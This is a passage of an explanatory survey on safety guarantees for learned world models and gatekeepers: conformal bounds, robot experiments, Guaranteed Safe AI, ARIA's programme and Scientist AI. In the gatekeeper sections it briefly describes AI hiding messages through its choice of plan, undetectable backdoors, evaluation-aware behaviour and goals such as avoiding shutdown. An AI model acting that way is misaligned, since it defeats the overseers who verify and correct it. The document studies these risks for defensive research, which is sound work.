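in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. If this position is greater than n, the list has no such score and the region becomes infinitely large. A finite region therefore requires n ≥ T/δ − 1.

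| Total failure probability δ | Steps T | Allowed per step | Fewest calibration samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 | 9,999 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.00001 | 99,999 |

A plan that is ten times longer or ten times safer needs ten times the data. A similar rule applied to the brake model of Lützow and colleagues, whose six fitted limits multiplied the data requirement by six. At the minimum sample size, the cut-off is the largest score in the sample, so one unusually large error can make the region too big to be useful.

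Data is easy to collect from simulated robots. Nath and colleagues had 80,000 calibration transitions for the rope, and used half to estimate Σ and half to find the cut-off. But neighbouring moments in an episode look much alike, and 40,000 transitions could come from as few as 500 episodes, so the count overstates how much variety the sample contains.

### Carrying the regions along the plan

An error at one step also shifts every later step. Suppose a latent state is a single number, each prediction can be off by up to 0.1, and errors carry over unchanged from step to step. After ten steps, the true value could be 1.0 away from the plan. If the robot instead corrects half of any deviation at each step, the largest possible deviation is half the previous one plus 0.1. It grows from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175, but never exceeds 0.2. If the safety limit is 1.0, a plan that stays below 0.8 is then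 safe as long as each prediction error is at most 0.1.

The planner, called SLS², does the same with up to 24 numbers. It uses system level synthesis, a technique from control theory, to choose the planned actions and the corrections together. It replaces the predictor with a linear approximation near the planned path, passes each error ellipsoid through that approximation and adds the results to get a tube around the path. The planner accepts a plan only if the whole tube stays inside the safe set. The tube must also stay within a region that holds about 90% of the calibration states, to keep the robot out of situations unlike those in its data.

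Nath and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the real latent states stay inside the tube throughout the plan with probability at least 1 − δ.

They tested the planner in simulation on three tasks, with 35 random start and goal pairs for each. A two-jointed arm had to avoid folding back on itself, a gripper had to move a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to carry a rope over a bump 16 cm high. The table gives the percentage of trials that stayed safe and, in brackets, the percentage that both stayed safe and reached the goal.

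| Planner | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS², with tubes | 100 (100) | 94 (94) | 100 (89) |
| Same constraints, without tubes | 100 (97) | 31 (28) | 69 (61) |
| Learned filter that overrides risky actions | 100 (100) | 0 (0) | 37 (37) |
| Planner that stays close to safe training examples | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 57 (57) |
| No safety constraint | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 54 (54) |

The top two rows give the most informative comparison, because both planners use the same world model and the same definition of safety. Without tubes, the planner took the height limit for the cube into account but broke it in more than two thirds of trials, because small prediction errors carried the gripper past it. The tubes added little computing time, but they made the robot more cautious. In four of the 35 rope trials, it stayed safe but never reached the goal.

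After 35 safe trials in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also tried their planner on two real arms and a real rope, but without tubes or safety constraints, so all the safety results come from simulation. Planning for the rope took 0.65 seconds per step, while the simulated data had 20 steps per second, so a real robot would have to move slowly or pause between steps.

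### What the 1 − δ depends on

The guarantee for the rope is weaker than the perfect score suggests. Nath and colleagues set the permitted failure probability, δ, to 0.1 for the arm and the cube but to 0.4 for the rope, and they don't specify whether δ applies to a whole plan or to each step. If it applies to a whole plan, which is the more favourable reading, the theorem guarantees at least a 60% probability that the rope's latent states stay inside the tube for one ten-step plan. Over eight such plans in a row, even with δ at 0.1, adding up the failure probabilities only limits the chance of at least one failure to 80%.

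The guarantee also requires the errors in use to be exchangeable with those in the calibration data. The researchers took the calibration data from the same expert episodes used to train the model, because the transitions resemble those that occur during planning. This could make the errors look too small, since networks usually predict best on episodes they learned from. The transitions also may not resemble those in planning for the cube task, where the trained model tended to make the arm lift the cube high and the safety constraint was there to make it behave differently. Keeping the robot in familiar states reduces this problem, but it can still take a new action in a familiar state.

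Another gap in the theorem is that it assumes the corrections work for the linear approximation of the predictor, but doesn't separately account for the difference between the approximation and the predictor. That difference may be negligible for short plans close to a smooth path, but the calibration doesn't measure it.

Even if the tube holds, "safe" means only that another learned network accepts the latent state. To train this classifier, the researchers generated images of the rope in many positions and used the simulator's geometry to label those that touched the bump. They then ran it on held-out images of violations and set its threshold high enough that it would wrongly accept a new violation with probability at most δ. This bound applies to violations drawn in the same way as the held-out ones, but a planner searches for the best path that the classifier accepts, and may end up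 where the classifier is wrong. The δ in the theorem covers only the tube, so the classifier's errors add to it.

A more recent method, *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026), keeps the latent world model but bounds errors in physical motion instead of in the latent space. It trains a second network to turn the model's predictions into physical motion and applies conformal prediction to the errors in that motion. A bound in centimetres is easier to audit than a bound on 24 unnamed latent variables. The guarantee still requires exchangeability and a safe backup plan at the start, and it holds only if the robot carries out the plan without replanning.

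### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

An error bound on latent states doesn't cover information that the encoder leaves out. The prediction error is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next image. If neither state includes a pan's temperature, the error can be tiny even when the pan is burning.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. A learned safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials when its world model was trained on colour and infrared images, but failed in 17 of 20 when the model was trained on colour images alone.

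Ordinary accuracy made the colour model look better than it was. A simple classifier that used the model's encoding judged correctly in 87% of cases whether the wax was too hot. But most of the images showed safe conditions, so a classifier can score well by nearly always answering "safe". When the researchers gave safe and unsafe images equal weight, its accuracy was only 63%. They also estimated that colour images remove at least 22% of the uncertainty about safety, and infrared images at least 80%.

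One remedy needs the infrared camera only during training. The researchers trained a model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone, and its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model's encoding still contained little information about the current temperature, and the filter intervened earlier and less consistently than the one with infrared input. Apparently, the filter had learned that lifting the pan helps but could not determine how hot the wax was.

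In another experiment, the camera could show a failure only after it had happened. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and had to avoid spilling more than five grains. In over half of the cases where a movement caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake just once.

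Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction to set the predicted probability at which the robot must stop, aiming to let through 12% of spills. The threshold was 24% for the model with touch and 2% for the model without. Each robot spilled rice in 7 of 50 trials (14%) with a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the robot with touch completed the movement in 60% of trials and the one without in 18%. Calibration made the robot without touch about as safe as the one with touch, but did so by stopping it in most of the harmless trials too.

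This result suggests that if the planner of Nath and colleagues had to keep wax from burning, a properly calibrated classifier would have to reject nearly everything, because images of overheated wax would look much like images of safe wax. That protects the pan only if whoever labels the calibration images measures the pan's temperature, which requires already knowing that temperature matters.

### Correcting the model while the robot moves

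A robot can also measure its model's errors during use by comparing each prediction with the next camera image. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a safety filter that becomes more conservative when these errors grow. An ordinary filter estimates a safety value for the predicted next latent state and hands control to a backup policy if that value is too low. The paper's filter searches a ball around the predicted state and uses the lowest value it finds there.

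The radius of the ball comes from adaptive conformal inference. It is a quantile of the errors observed so far, at level 1 − αₜ, and after each step

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where α is the target share of misses and missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. The level starts at 80%. A miss raises it by four percentage points and a hit lowers it by one, so the level holds steady when one error in five exceeds the radius.

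With these settings, the share of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T, which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. This holds for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not. The bound applies only to the average, so all the misses could fall in the few seconds when the robot is next to something fragile.

The researchers also cap the radius, because a very large ball would include latent states that correspond to no physical situation. The radius starts at this cap, so the filter is most conservative before it has observed many errors. The guarantee for the capped version again requires exchangeability. In their simulated robot experiments, the guarantee is that, with 95% probability, the fraction of steps that fall outside the ball is at most 0.3 plus the 17/T term.

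In a simple test, a simulated car drove into a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. A common way to detect such changes is to train several networks and see whether their predictions disagree. Here they barely disagreed, because all of them had learned from the same data and made the same mistake. Cao and Bansal call this "confidently wrong". Another filter also missed the change, because it compared its safety estimates with each other rather than with the camera images. The car hit an obstacle with both methods. The observed prediction error jumped as soon as the car sped up, and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

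The researchers replayed recorded movements on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, testing four filters over 480 runs in all. When they fed the world models images that were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many of the failing runs as the best competing filter. The advantage was less clear in a simulated task with a fragile vase. A filter that treats every unfamiliar state as dangerous had the fewest failures in that task under changed conditions, although it often left the robot stuck.

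Cao and Bansal say that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. Like the alarm on the warehouse cart, the method helps only if the backup can still prevent the accident. When the filter takes over, the robot makes movements that may be missing from the calibration data, which undermines the assumption of exchangeability. The filter, too, compares one latent state with another, so it would probably not detect the overheating wax.

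### Error bounds from known equations

Engineers computed with compressed states long before neural networks did, according to Ghosh's position paper (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*. A reduced-order model replaces a slow, detailed simulation with a few numbers. One common method takes many snapshots of a system, such as the temperatures throughout a room, and finds the few spatial patterns that account for most of the variation. The state is then a list of how strongly each pattern is present.

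If the equations that govern the system are known, they can also bound the error of the shortcut. Suppose a room is x degrees warmer than the air supplied to it, and the difference shrinks according to

dx/dt = −0.5x,

with time in minutes. An approximate solution won't satisfy the equation exactly, but a computer can insert it and see how far the two sides differ. If they never differ by more than 0.1 degrees per minute and the approximation starts at the right temperature, its error can never exceed 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 degrees. The bound holds for starting temperatures that nobody has ever recorded, whereas a conformal bound covers only conditions like those in its sample. It fails if the equation is wrong, for example because someone has left a door open.

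Ghosh's main example is a research data centre from the early 2010s. About 100 temperature readings went into a model with ten or fewer numbers, which predicted the effect of changing the air conditioning. Before each prediction, the system calculated how far wrong the prediction could be. This bound was a few per cent for conditions within the range already measured and about 10% for conditions outside it. The system treated predictions more than some tens of seconds ahead as unreliable. It cut the energy used for cooling by tens of per cent. The bound relied partly on experiment, because engineers had to measure some of the model's constants in that building.

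Reduced-order models can use fixed patterns to describe a room that warms and cools as a whole, but they would need a great many to describe a sharp front of hot air moving across it. Their constants don't carry over to another building, and an error bound that lasts for seconds is of little use for planning an afternoon. Ghosh concedes that learned models are better in all three respects, but objects that conformal guarantees are weakest when an operator tries something new, which is when a guarantee matters most. He proposes using a learned model to generate actions and a reduced-order model to reject any that it can't certify. This could suit cooling systems and power grids, where engineers know the equations. No equation governs the 24 numbers that represent the rope, so checking the rope robot's actions this way would require a separate physical model and a way to measure the rope's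 position.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that an agent measure its model's error as part of learning. The agent would learn a simplified model small enough for a verification program to check, along with a bound, called the abstraction error, on how far the model's transition probabilities and rewards differ from those of the real environment. If the data show that hot and cool wax lead to different outcomes, the bound could in principle expose a model that treats them as the same state. The agent would update the bound as it gathered experience, and would collect more data or refuse a risky change of behaviour when the safety margin became too small.

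The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error tend to be conservative, and that many assume either a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment. In his example, a delivery robot that learned to navigate a warehouse in its main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. A bound estimated from the corridor doesn't cover the shortcut, so the verifier would have to mark that route as uncertified until the robot had collected data there.

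## Guaranteed Safe AI: requiring a checkable world model for advanced AI

The rope robot's world model consisted of 24 unnamed numbers, so the only way to bound its errors was to sample them. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues named and defined Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to hold advanced AI to a stricter standard. The AI itself could remain opaque, but its plans would take effect only with a proof that they meet a specification according to an explicit world model. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Tegmark and Omohundro, who both later contributed to the 2024 paper, had already argued for a more sweeping version in which computers, drones and laboratory machines would not operate without such a proof.

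### How the gatekeeper works

Suppose an AI plans which power stations run each hour. Engineers write a model of the grid, with ranges for demand and for the number of stations that may fail at once. They also write a specification, for example that the grid's frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The AI proposes a schedule and a proof that the frequency stays within those limits for every demand and failure the model allows. A separate program, the verifier, checks the proof. The grid follows the schedule if the proof is valid; otherwise the existing controller keeps running it. The model, the specification and the verifier together form a gatekeeper between the AI and the grid.

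The AI can submit single actions, each with its own proof, or a whole controller with one proof covering everything the controller will do. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proof that harm is impossible, a proven upper limit on its probability or, failing that, an estimate that is certain to approach such a limit as computing time increases. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at Level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure is at Level 9, while Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. Only Levels 8 to 10 give what they call strong guarantees.

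The AI can stay unreadable because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 without knowing how the factors were found. A proof checker similarly tests each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, and according to Dalrymple and colleagues, humans can write one in a few hundred lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, so the check works even if the AI is hostile.

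A readable world model may also be easier to produce than a readable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than any strategy for playing it well, though they say this could differ in other domains. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep neural networks out of most deployed systems. Under their proposal, AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof of its properties, and certified hardware would run only this code. Michaud and colleagues showed that networks can be converted into programs automatically, but so far this has worked only for very small networks.

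A gatekeeper enforces only what the specification covers. If 1,024 schedules meet the specification, the AI can choose any of them, and its choice could send a hidden ten-bit message to another system. Requiring a proof that the schedule is the only acceptable one would leave the AI able only to give the answer or withhold it, but few practical problems have only one acceptable answer.

Dalrymple and colleagues list possible applications of very different difficulty:

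| Task | Specification | What the world model has to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program into another language | The same behaviour, with no security flaws of specified kinds | The permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
| Managing a data centre | Efficient, lawful and secure use of the computers | The hardware, its users and the barriers between them |
| Medical diagnosis | Correct diagnoses and effective treatments | The human body and the environmental causes of disease |
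| Stabilising the climate | A stable climate and healthy ecosystems | How the climate responds to each intervention |

Software verification already does something close to the first task. A sound model for either of the last two tasks would have to cover much of biology or Earth science.

### Why the proposal doesn't rely on testing

Testers can show that an AI fails but not that it never will. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT underwent months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a backdoor in an AI that is practically impossible to detect without knowing its trigger. If the trigger were a random string of 128 bits, a tester who tried a trillion strings a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

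Test results apply to real use only if the test resembles it. An AI trying to subvert an evaluation could look for signs that it was being tested and behave well only then. Powerful AI would also change the world around it, so Dalrymple and colleagues say engineers should assume distribution shift will occur. They compare the current situation to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The analogy supports having a theory, but bridge designers also learned from testing materials and investigating collapses. The paper itself recommends a portfolio of methods, from low-effort evaluations to full proofs.

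Testing can miss harmful inputs that an adversary later finds. A safety proof that covers every input the world model allows rules this out for those inputs. But the proof still depends on the model matching the world, much as testing depends on the test resembling real use.

### Complexity and unmeasured starting conditions

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough model of the situations that matter most, because biology, economies and human behaviour have no complete set of known rules. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. This is correct, but the guarantee may become too weak to be useful.

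They also argue that an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans only if it can predict their results, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible too. But the AI's predictions may come from weights that nobody can interpret. A gatekeeper also has to be right about every plan it lets through, while an attacker only has to be right about one plan that works.

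Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because a regulator can dispute a written assumption. But making assumptions explicit doesn't show that a useful proof is available. Without an accurate model, nobody can guarantee that an AI is safe, but other methods might still make it safer.

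Even perfect physical laws don't specify the present state of the world, and we are far from being able to measure the full state of a human body. When researchers mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, they collected 1.4 petabytes of data, and a whole brain is about a million times larger. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and suggest inferring the missing facts from data while allowing cautiously for what remains unknown.

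A range can often replace an exact measurement. If the warehouse cart is moving at between 9.5 and 10.5 m/s and its brakes slow it by at least 1 m/s every second, it stops within 10.5²/2, or about 55 m. This works because the uncertainty about the cart's speed grows very little. In a chaotic system whose uncertainty doubles at every step, a temperature known to within half a degree would be uncertain by 512 degrees after ten steps. Engineers design thermostats and power grids to damp disturbances, so ranges work much better for them than for a storm or an epidemic.

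### Useful bounds outside closed domains

A further objection is that, outside closed and well-understood domains, any model broad enough to be sound will be too broad for proving anything interesting. The cases so far give this some support. The brake model of Lützow and colleagues had six fitted limits, and Bak and Tran used five numbers to describe two aircraft and assumed perfect sensors. People's behavior after reading a chatbot's reply has no comparable limits.

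In an open domain, researchers would have to find a simple property that still implies safety. To show that a virus can't infect people, for example, they might be able to check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, instead of simulating a human body for years. A rule that rejected every virus that could enter human cells would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, but a sound model is allowed to reject harmless cases. The check would still need reliable predictions for every pair of viral protein and cell-surface protein, and it wouldn't cover other kinds of harm, such as a gene for a toxin.

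The argument for the proposal's importance concerns AI that could act almost anywhere, but the argument for its feasibility relies on narrower examples, such as power grids and software. Supporters can answer that many narrow applications, each with its own model, might together cover a lot of valuable work. Gatekeepers could then be worth building, but they would not protect against a general-purpose AI that people use without one.

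### Pricing in the model's errors

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model with the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the highest chance of an error at each of n steps (see the first section). The last column of the table shows how many consecutive error-free steps someone would have to observe to conclude, with 95% confidence, that ε is no larger than the stated value.

| ε | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Error-free observations needed |
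|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | Below 0.001 | About 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | About 30,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | About 300,000 |

The formula makes sense only if "wrong" has a clear meaning. A model that predicts exactly one value is slightly wrong at almost every step, but for a set-valued model, "wrong" can mean that the real outcome falls outside the predicted set.

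It also needs ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the earlier steps went as predicted. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the safe bound is 1 − nε. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.90 after 100 steps and zero after 1,000. It falls to zero because, if no two errors ever occur together, the chances over 1,000 steps can add up to 1, making exactly one error certain.

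Model errors are rarely independent from one step to the next, though. If the floor is wet, the cart's model is wrong at every step until the floor dries. If there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important about the whole situation, the guarantee can't exceed 95%, however small ε is otherwise, and no number of observations on dry floors would reveal the omission.

Measuring ε also has the problem that Dalrymple and colleagues identified in testing. The 300,000 steps are informative only if they resemble the steps the AI will take. With a capable planner this is unlikely, because it searches for plans that look good in the model, and some plans look good only because the model is wrong about them. For example, the faulty program in Aguilar Martín's game Beacon hardly ever erred in random games but erred in every game between competent players. An ε measured on ordinary behaviour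 could be far too low for behaviour that an AI has optimised against the model.

The formula still shows how accurate a model would have to be. Many AI systems can share the same model, so evidence from checking it accumulates, which is an advantage over testing each new AI. Independent safeguards would help too. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are unrelated, both fail once in a million. But safeguards that share a source of information may not be independent. Cao and Bansal's simulated car hit an obstacle because several networks trained on the same data all made the same mistake.

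Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a limited time and requiring a new proof afterwards. This makes each proof easier, but doesn't reduce the total risk by itself. Ten approvals of 100 steps each, with ε = 0.001, again give a 0.37 probability of staying safe for all 1,000 steps. Renewal lowers the risk only if somebody checks between approvals whether the model has started to fail.

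### Monitoring and a backup

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a runtime monitor, like the cart's, that disables the AI when the world model's predictions fail. A self-driving car can't safely switch off its controller on a motorway, so the system also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

The safety proof holds only where the world model is correct, so a monitor is used to detect cases where the model is wrong. Critics object that anyone who really had a guarantee would not need a monitor. They are right that the proof alone guarantees nothing about the real world, but a conditional guarantee is compatible with monitoring. Even so, the word "guaranteed" overstates the safety that the proof and monitor can provide together.

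A backup can also make the proof easier, because the gatekeeper only has to check that the backup will still work after the next step, not predict the AI's whole route. Suppose the cart is 70 m from a wall and moving at 10 m/s, and its backup brakes slow it by at least 0.8 m/s every second, even on a wet floor. It needs up to 62.5 m to stop. If the AI proposes holding its speed for another second, the gatekeeper rejects this and brakes at once, because the cart would end up 60 m from the wall. At 80 m, the gatekeeper would allow the extra second, because the cart would still have 70 m in which to stop.

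This makes safety depend mostly on the backup. If the backup's proof assumed the dry-floor figure of 1 m/s every second, the gatekeeper would permit the extra second at 70 m and the cart could hit the wall. A backup therefore has to rely on weaker assumptions than the main controller, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for self-driving cars.

Some situations have no safe state to return to. For example, restoring a backup can't make someone forget a message they have read or contain a pathogen that has escaped. A monitor can also miss the danger if its sensors don't measure the right quantity, just as the colour camera didn't measure the temperature of the wax.

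### A DNA synthesiser that follows a list

The right specification can avoid much of the modelling. Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make its DNA. They want every stage to require a proof of safety, including the synthesis machine. There are several ways to specify what that machine may do:

| Rule for the machine | What the proof has to model | What can still go wrong |
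|---|---|---|
| Make a sequence only if its risk of harm is below a set limit | The machine, and how DNA sequences cause disease | The model of disease is wrong |
| Never make a pathogen on a list | The machine, and what counts as a version of each pathogen | Someone orders a harmful sequence that isn't listed |
| Make only the sequences on a list | The machine | The list contains a harmful sequence, or someone joins permitted pieces into one |

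Dalrymple and colleagues present the first rule as the more ambitious goal for screening DNA orders and the second as achievable in the near term. But a list of forbidden sequences is hard to complete. DNA has about three ways on average to encode each building block of a protein, so roughly 3¹⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, different DNA sequences can encode a protein of 100 blocks, and the machine would have to recognise all of them.

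A list of permitted sequences, or whitelist, avoids this problem because the machine refuses anything unfamiliar. If L is the list, the specification is

for every sequence s, the machine makes s only if s is in L.

Proving this requires a model of the machine's software and hardware, but not of viruses or human bodies. The people who compile the list, such as a biosafety board, must still decide which sequences are harmful, and they do so by audit rather than proof. The drawback is that researchers can't order a new sequence until the board has approved it.

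The proof also covers only the design, so a buyer or inspector has to establish that the actual machine in the laboratory matches it and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys, but warn that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. A terrorist group could also look for a synthesiser without the safeguard, so the rule protects the public only if it applies to nearly every machine.

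### Certificates that a neural network finds

Even with a good model and specification, someone has to find the proof. The cart's proof depended on noticing that x + v²/2 never increases while the brakes work. For a complicated system, such a quantity can be very hard to find by hand.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes using neural networks to search for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies the desired property. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. A system with such a function moves towards its target, much as a ball that keeps losing energy settles at the bottom of a bowl.

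Suppose a system has two numbers, x and y, which should both go to zero, and each step replaces (x, y) with (y, x/2). A network might first propose V = x² + y². The checker finds a counterexample, because the state (0, 1) becomes (1, 0) and V stays at 1. The network then tries V = x² + 2y², and the check takes one line:

y² + 2(x/2)² = ½(x² + 2y²).

The new value is always half the old one, so x and y both go to zero from any starting point. Nobody has to trust the network or know how it found the formula. In Ammann's plan, the software would store certificates alongside the world models they apply to and feed counterexamples back into the search.

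Certificates also exist for systems with random events. Suppose a quantity V is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. If V starts at 0.01, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. The probability of staying safe is therefore at least 99% over any number of steps, whereas (1 − ε)ⁿ shrinks as n grows. This guarantee holds only within the model.

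The line of algebra above is easy to check because the formula is short. When V is a neural network, the checker has to prove that V decreases in every state of a continuous region. This is much like the proofs about the collision-avoidance networks, some of which took many hours or timed out. Ammann expects that checking will still take far less work than searching. She argues that if AI takes over the search, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and people will need to audit those with particular care.

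### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Ammann's plan is part of a £59m programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. The programme began in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as its first director, and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann, it originally aimed to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

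ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* lists the three parts of the programme's original design. The first would develop languages and software for writing world models and checking proofs. The second would give £18m to a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. The third would apply the results to problems such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA selected 22 projects for the theoretical work on languages alone, which aims to represent uncertainty both when probabilities are known and when they are not. By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

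In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for final applications, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's reasons. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the £18m was meant to develop. He had also concluded that he probably wouldn't have chosen any of the applicants. The money went to the tools instead, and ARIA extended their scope from controlling physical systems to software and hardware. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

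ARIA then dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications, but existing projects were to continue to their scheduled end. According to a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, these applications were meant to show a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved it wrong. Nora Ammann became director and Dalrymple moved to an advisory role. In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme therefore now aims mainly to make society more resilient.

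Both reasons expose a weakness in the gatekeeper, though neither implies that the mathematics failed. A gatekeeper restrains only an AI that has to pass through it, and better proofs can't change that. Tegmark and Omohundro would solve the problem with hardware that runs only certified code, but this requires global standards, which would need much the same international agreement that ARIA no longer expects soon.

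The programme's first application is now cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier programme by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. Formal verification has historically taken much more work as systems grow, and ARIA hopes that AI can reduce that work. Cybersecurity also suits the method because a program's code already specifies what the program should do at each step, as the rules of a game do. The proofs still rely on assumptions about the hardware and what an attacker can do. ARIA (2026) presents verified software as a way to remove whole classes of weakness, so that defenders can focus their limited resources on other threats.

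The cybersecurity call offered £20m for projects that work in eight-week sprints, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts each team's award at £2.5m to £3.5m. ARIA has since committed £22m to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The projects will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware of the size and quality that industry uses.

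ARIA highlights one of the earlier projects on physical applications, which deals with pharmaceutical supply chains. The team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for AI. It is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. ARIA's account includes no proven safety bound or measured saving, so it is not yet evidence that a gatekeeper works in a physical industry.

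## Scientist AI: a neural network that weighs explicit theories

A gatekeeper can check plans only against a world model that somebody has already written, and nobody has written a good enough one for much of biology and social life. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would write many candidate models and track how plausible each one is. It would explain observations and answer questions, and it could estimate whether another AI's planned action would cause harm.

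Bengio and colleagues argue that training an AI to imitate people or maximise rewards may give it unintended goals, such as avoiding shutdown. In their account, an AI poses this danger only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act. They therefore propose Scientist AI, which would be intelligent but have no goals, and would act only by giving probabilities.

### Theories, weights and answers

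One neural network, which the paper calls the world model, generates causal theories, which are statements in ordinary or formal language about what causes what. A second network, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories' predictions. People can read the theories because they are explicit, but the networks that propose them, estimate their weights and compute the answers are learned. This puts Scientist AI at about Level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

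A theory's weight is its probability in light of the data. By Bayes' rule,

weight ∝ prior × probability of the data if the theory is true,

where the prior is the theory's plausibility before any data. Bengio and colleagues want a prior that favours simple theories by halving with every extra bit needed to write the theory down.

Suppose the warehouse cart's last two stops were both longer than 32 m. In theory A the brakes are sound, and 60% of stops are that long. In theory B the brakes leak, and 80% are. Theory B takes four more bits to write down, so its prior is 16 times smaller. The weights are then in the ratio

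16 × 0.6² to 1 × 0.8², or 5.76 to 0.64,

which gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1. If A predicts that the cart's next trip will end in a collision with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.5, the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report 0.01. Bengio and colleagues see this kind of overconfidence as a common fault of ordinary training, which can settle on one explanation when several fit the data.

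There are far too many possible theories about the world to list and average over exactly, so the inference machine learns to estimate the average. It can train on imaginary cases that the theories generate, which reduces the need for real data.

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes a small working system of a similar kind, for a game in which players discover a hidden rule about arrangements of blocks. The language model GPT-5-mini is shown an arrangement that fits the rule and proposes 35 candidate rules in English, such as "there must be a red block touching a pyramid". The agent translates each candidate into code, runs the code on arrangements already known to fit or break the rule, and weights the candidates by the results. It labels a new arrangement by taking a weighted average of the candidates' predictions. For its next experiment, it picks the arrangement that should change the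 weights most.

### The cautious rule

An average can hide a serious risk. If the cart's brakes leak, the chance of a collision is 0.5, more than eight times the average of 0.059. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an action by the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. The product is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for theory A and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for theory B, so the rule uses B's prediction of 0.5. If the warehouse accepts a risk of up to 0.1, this rule would block a trip that the average would allow.

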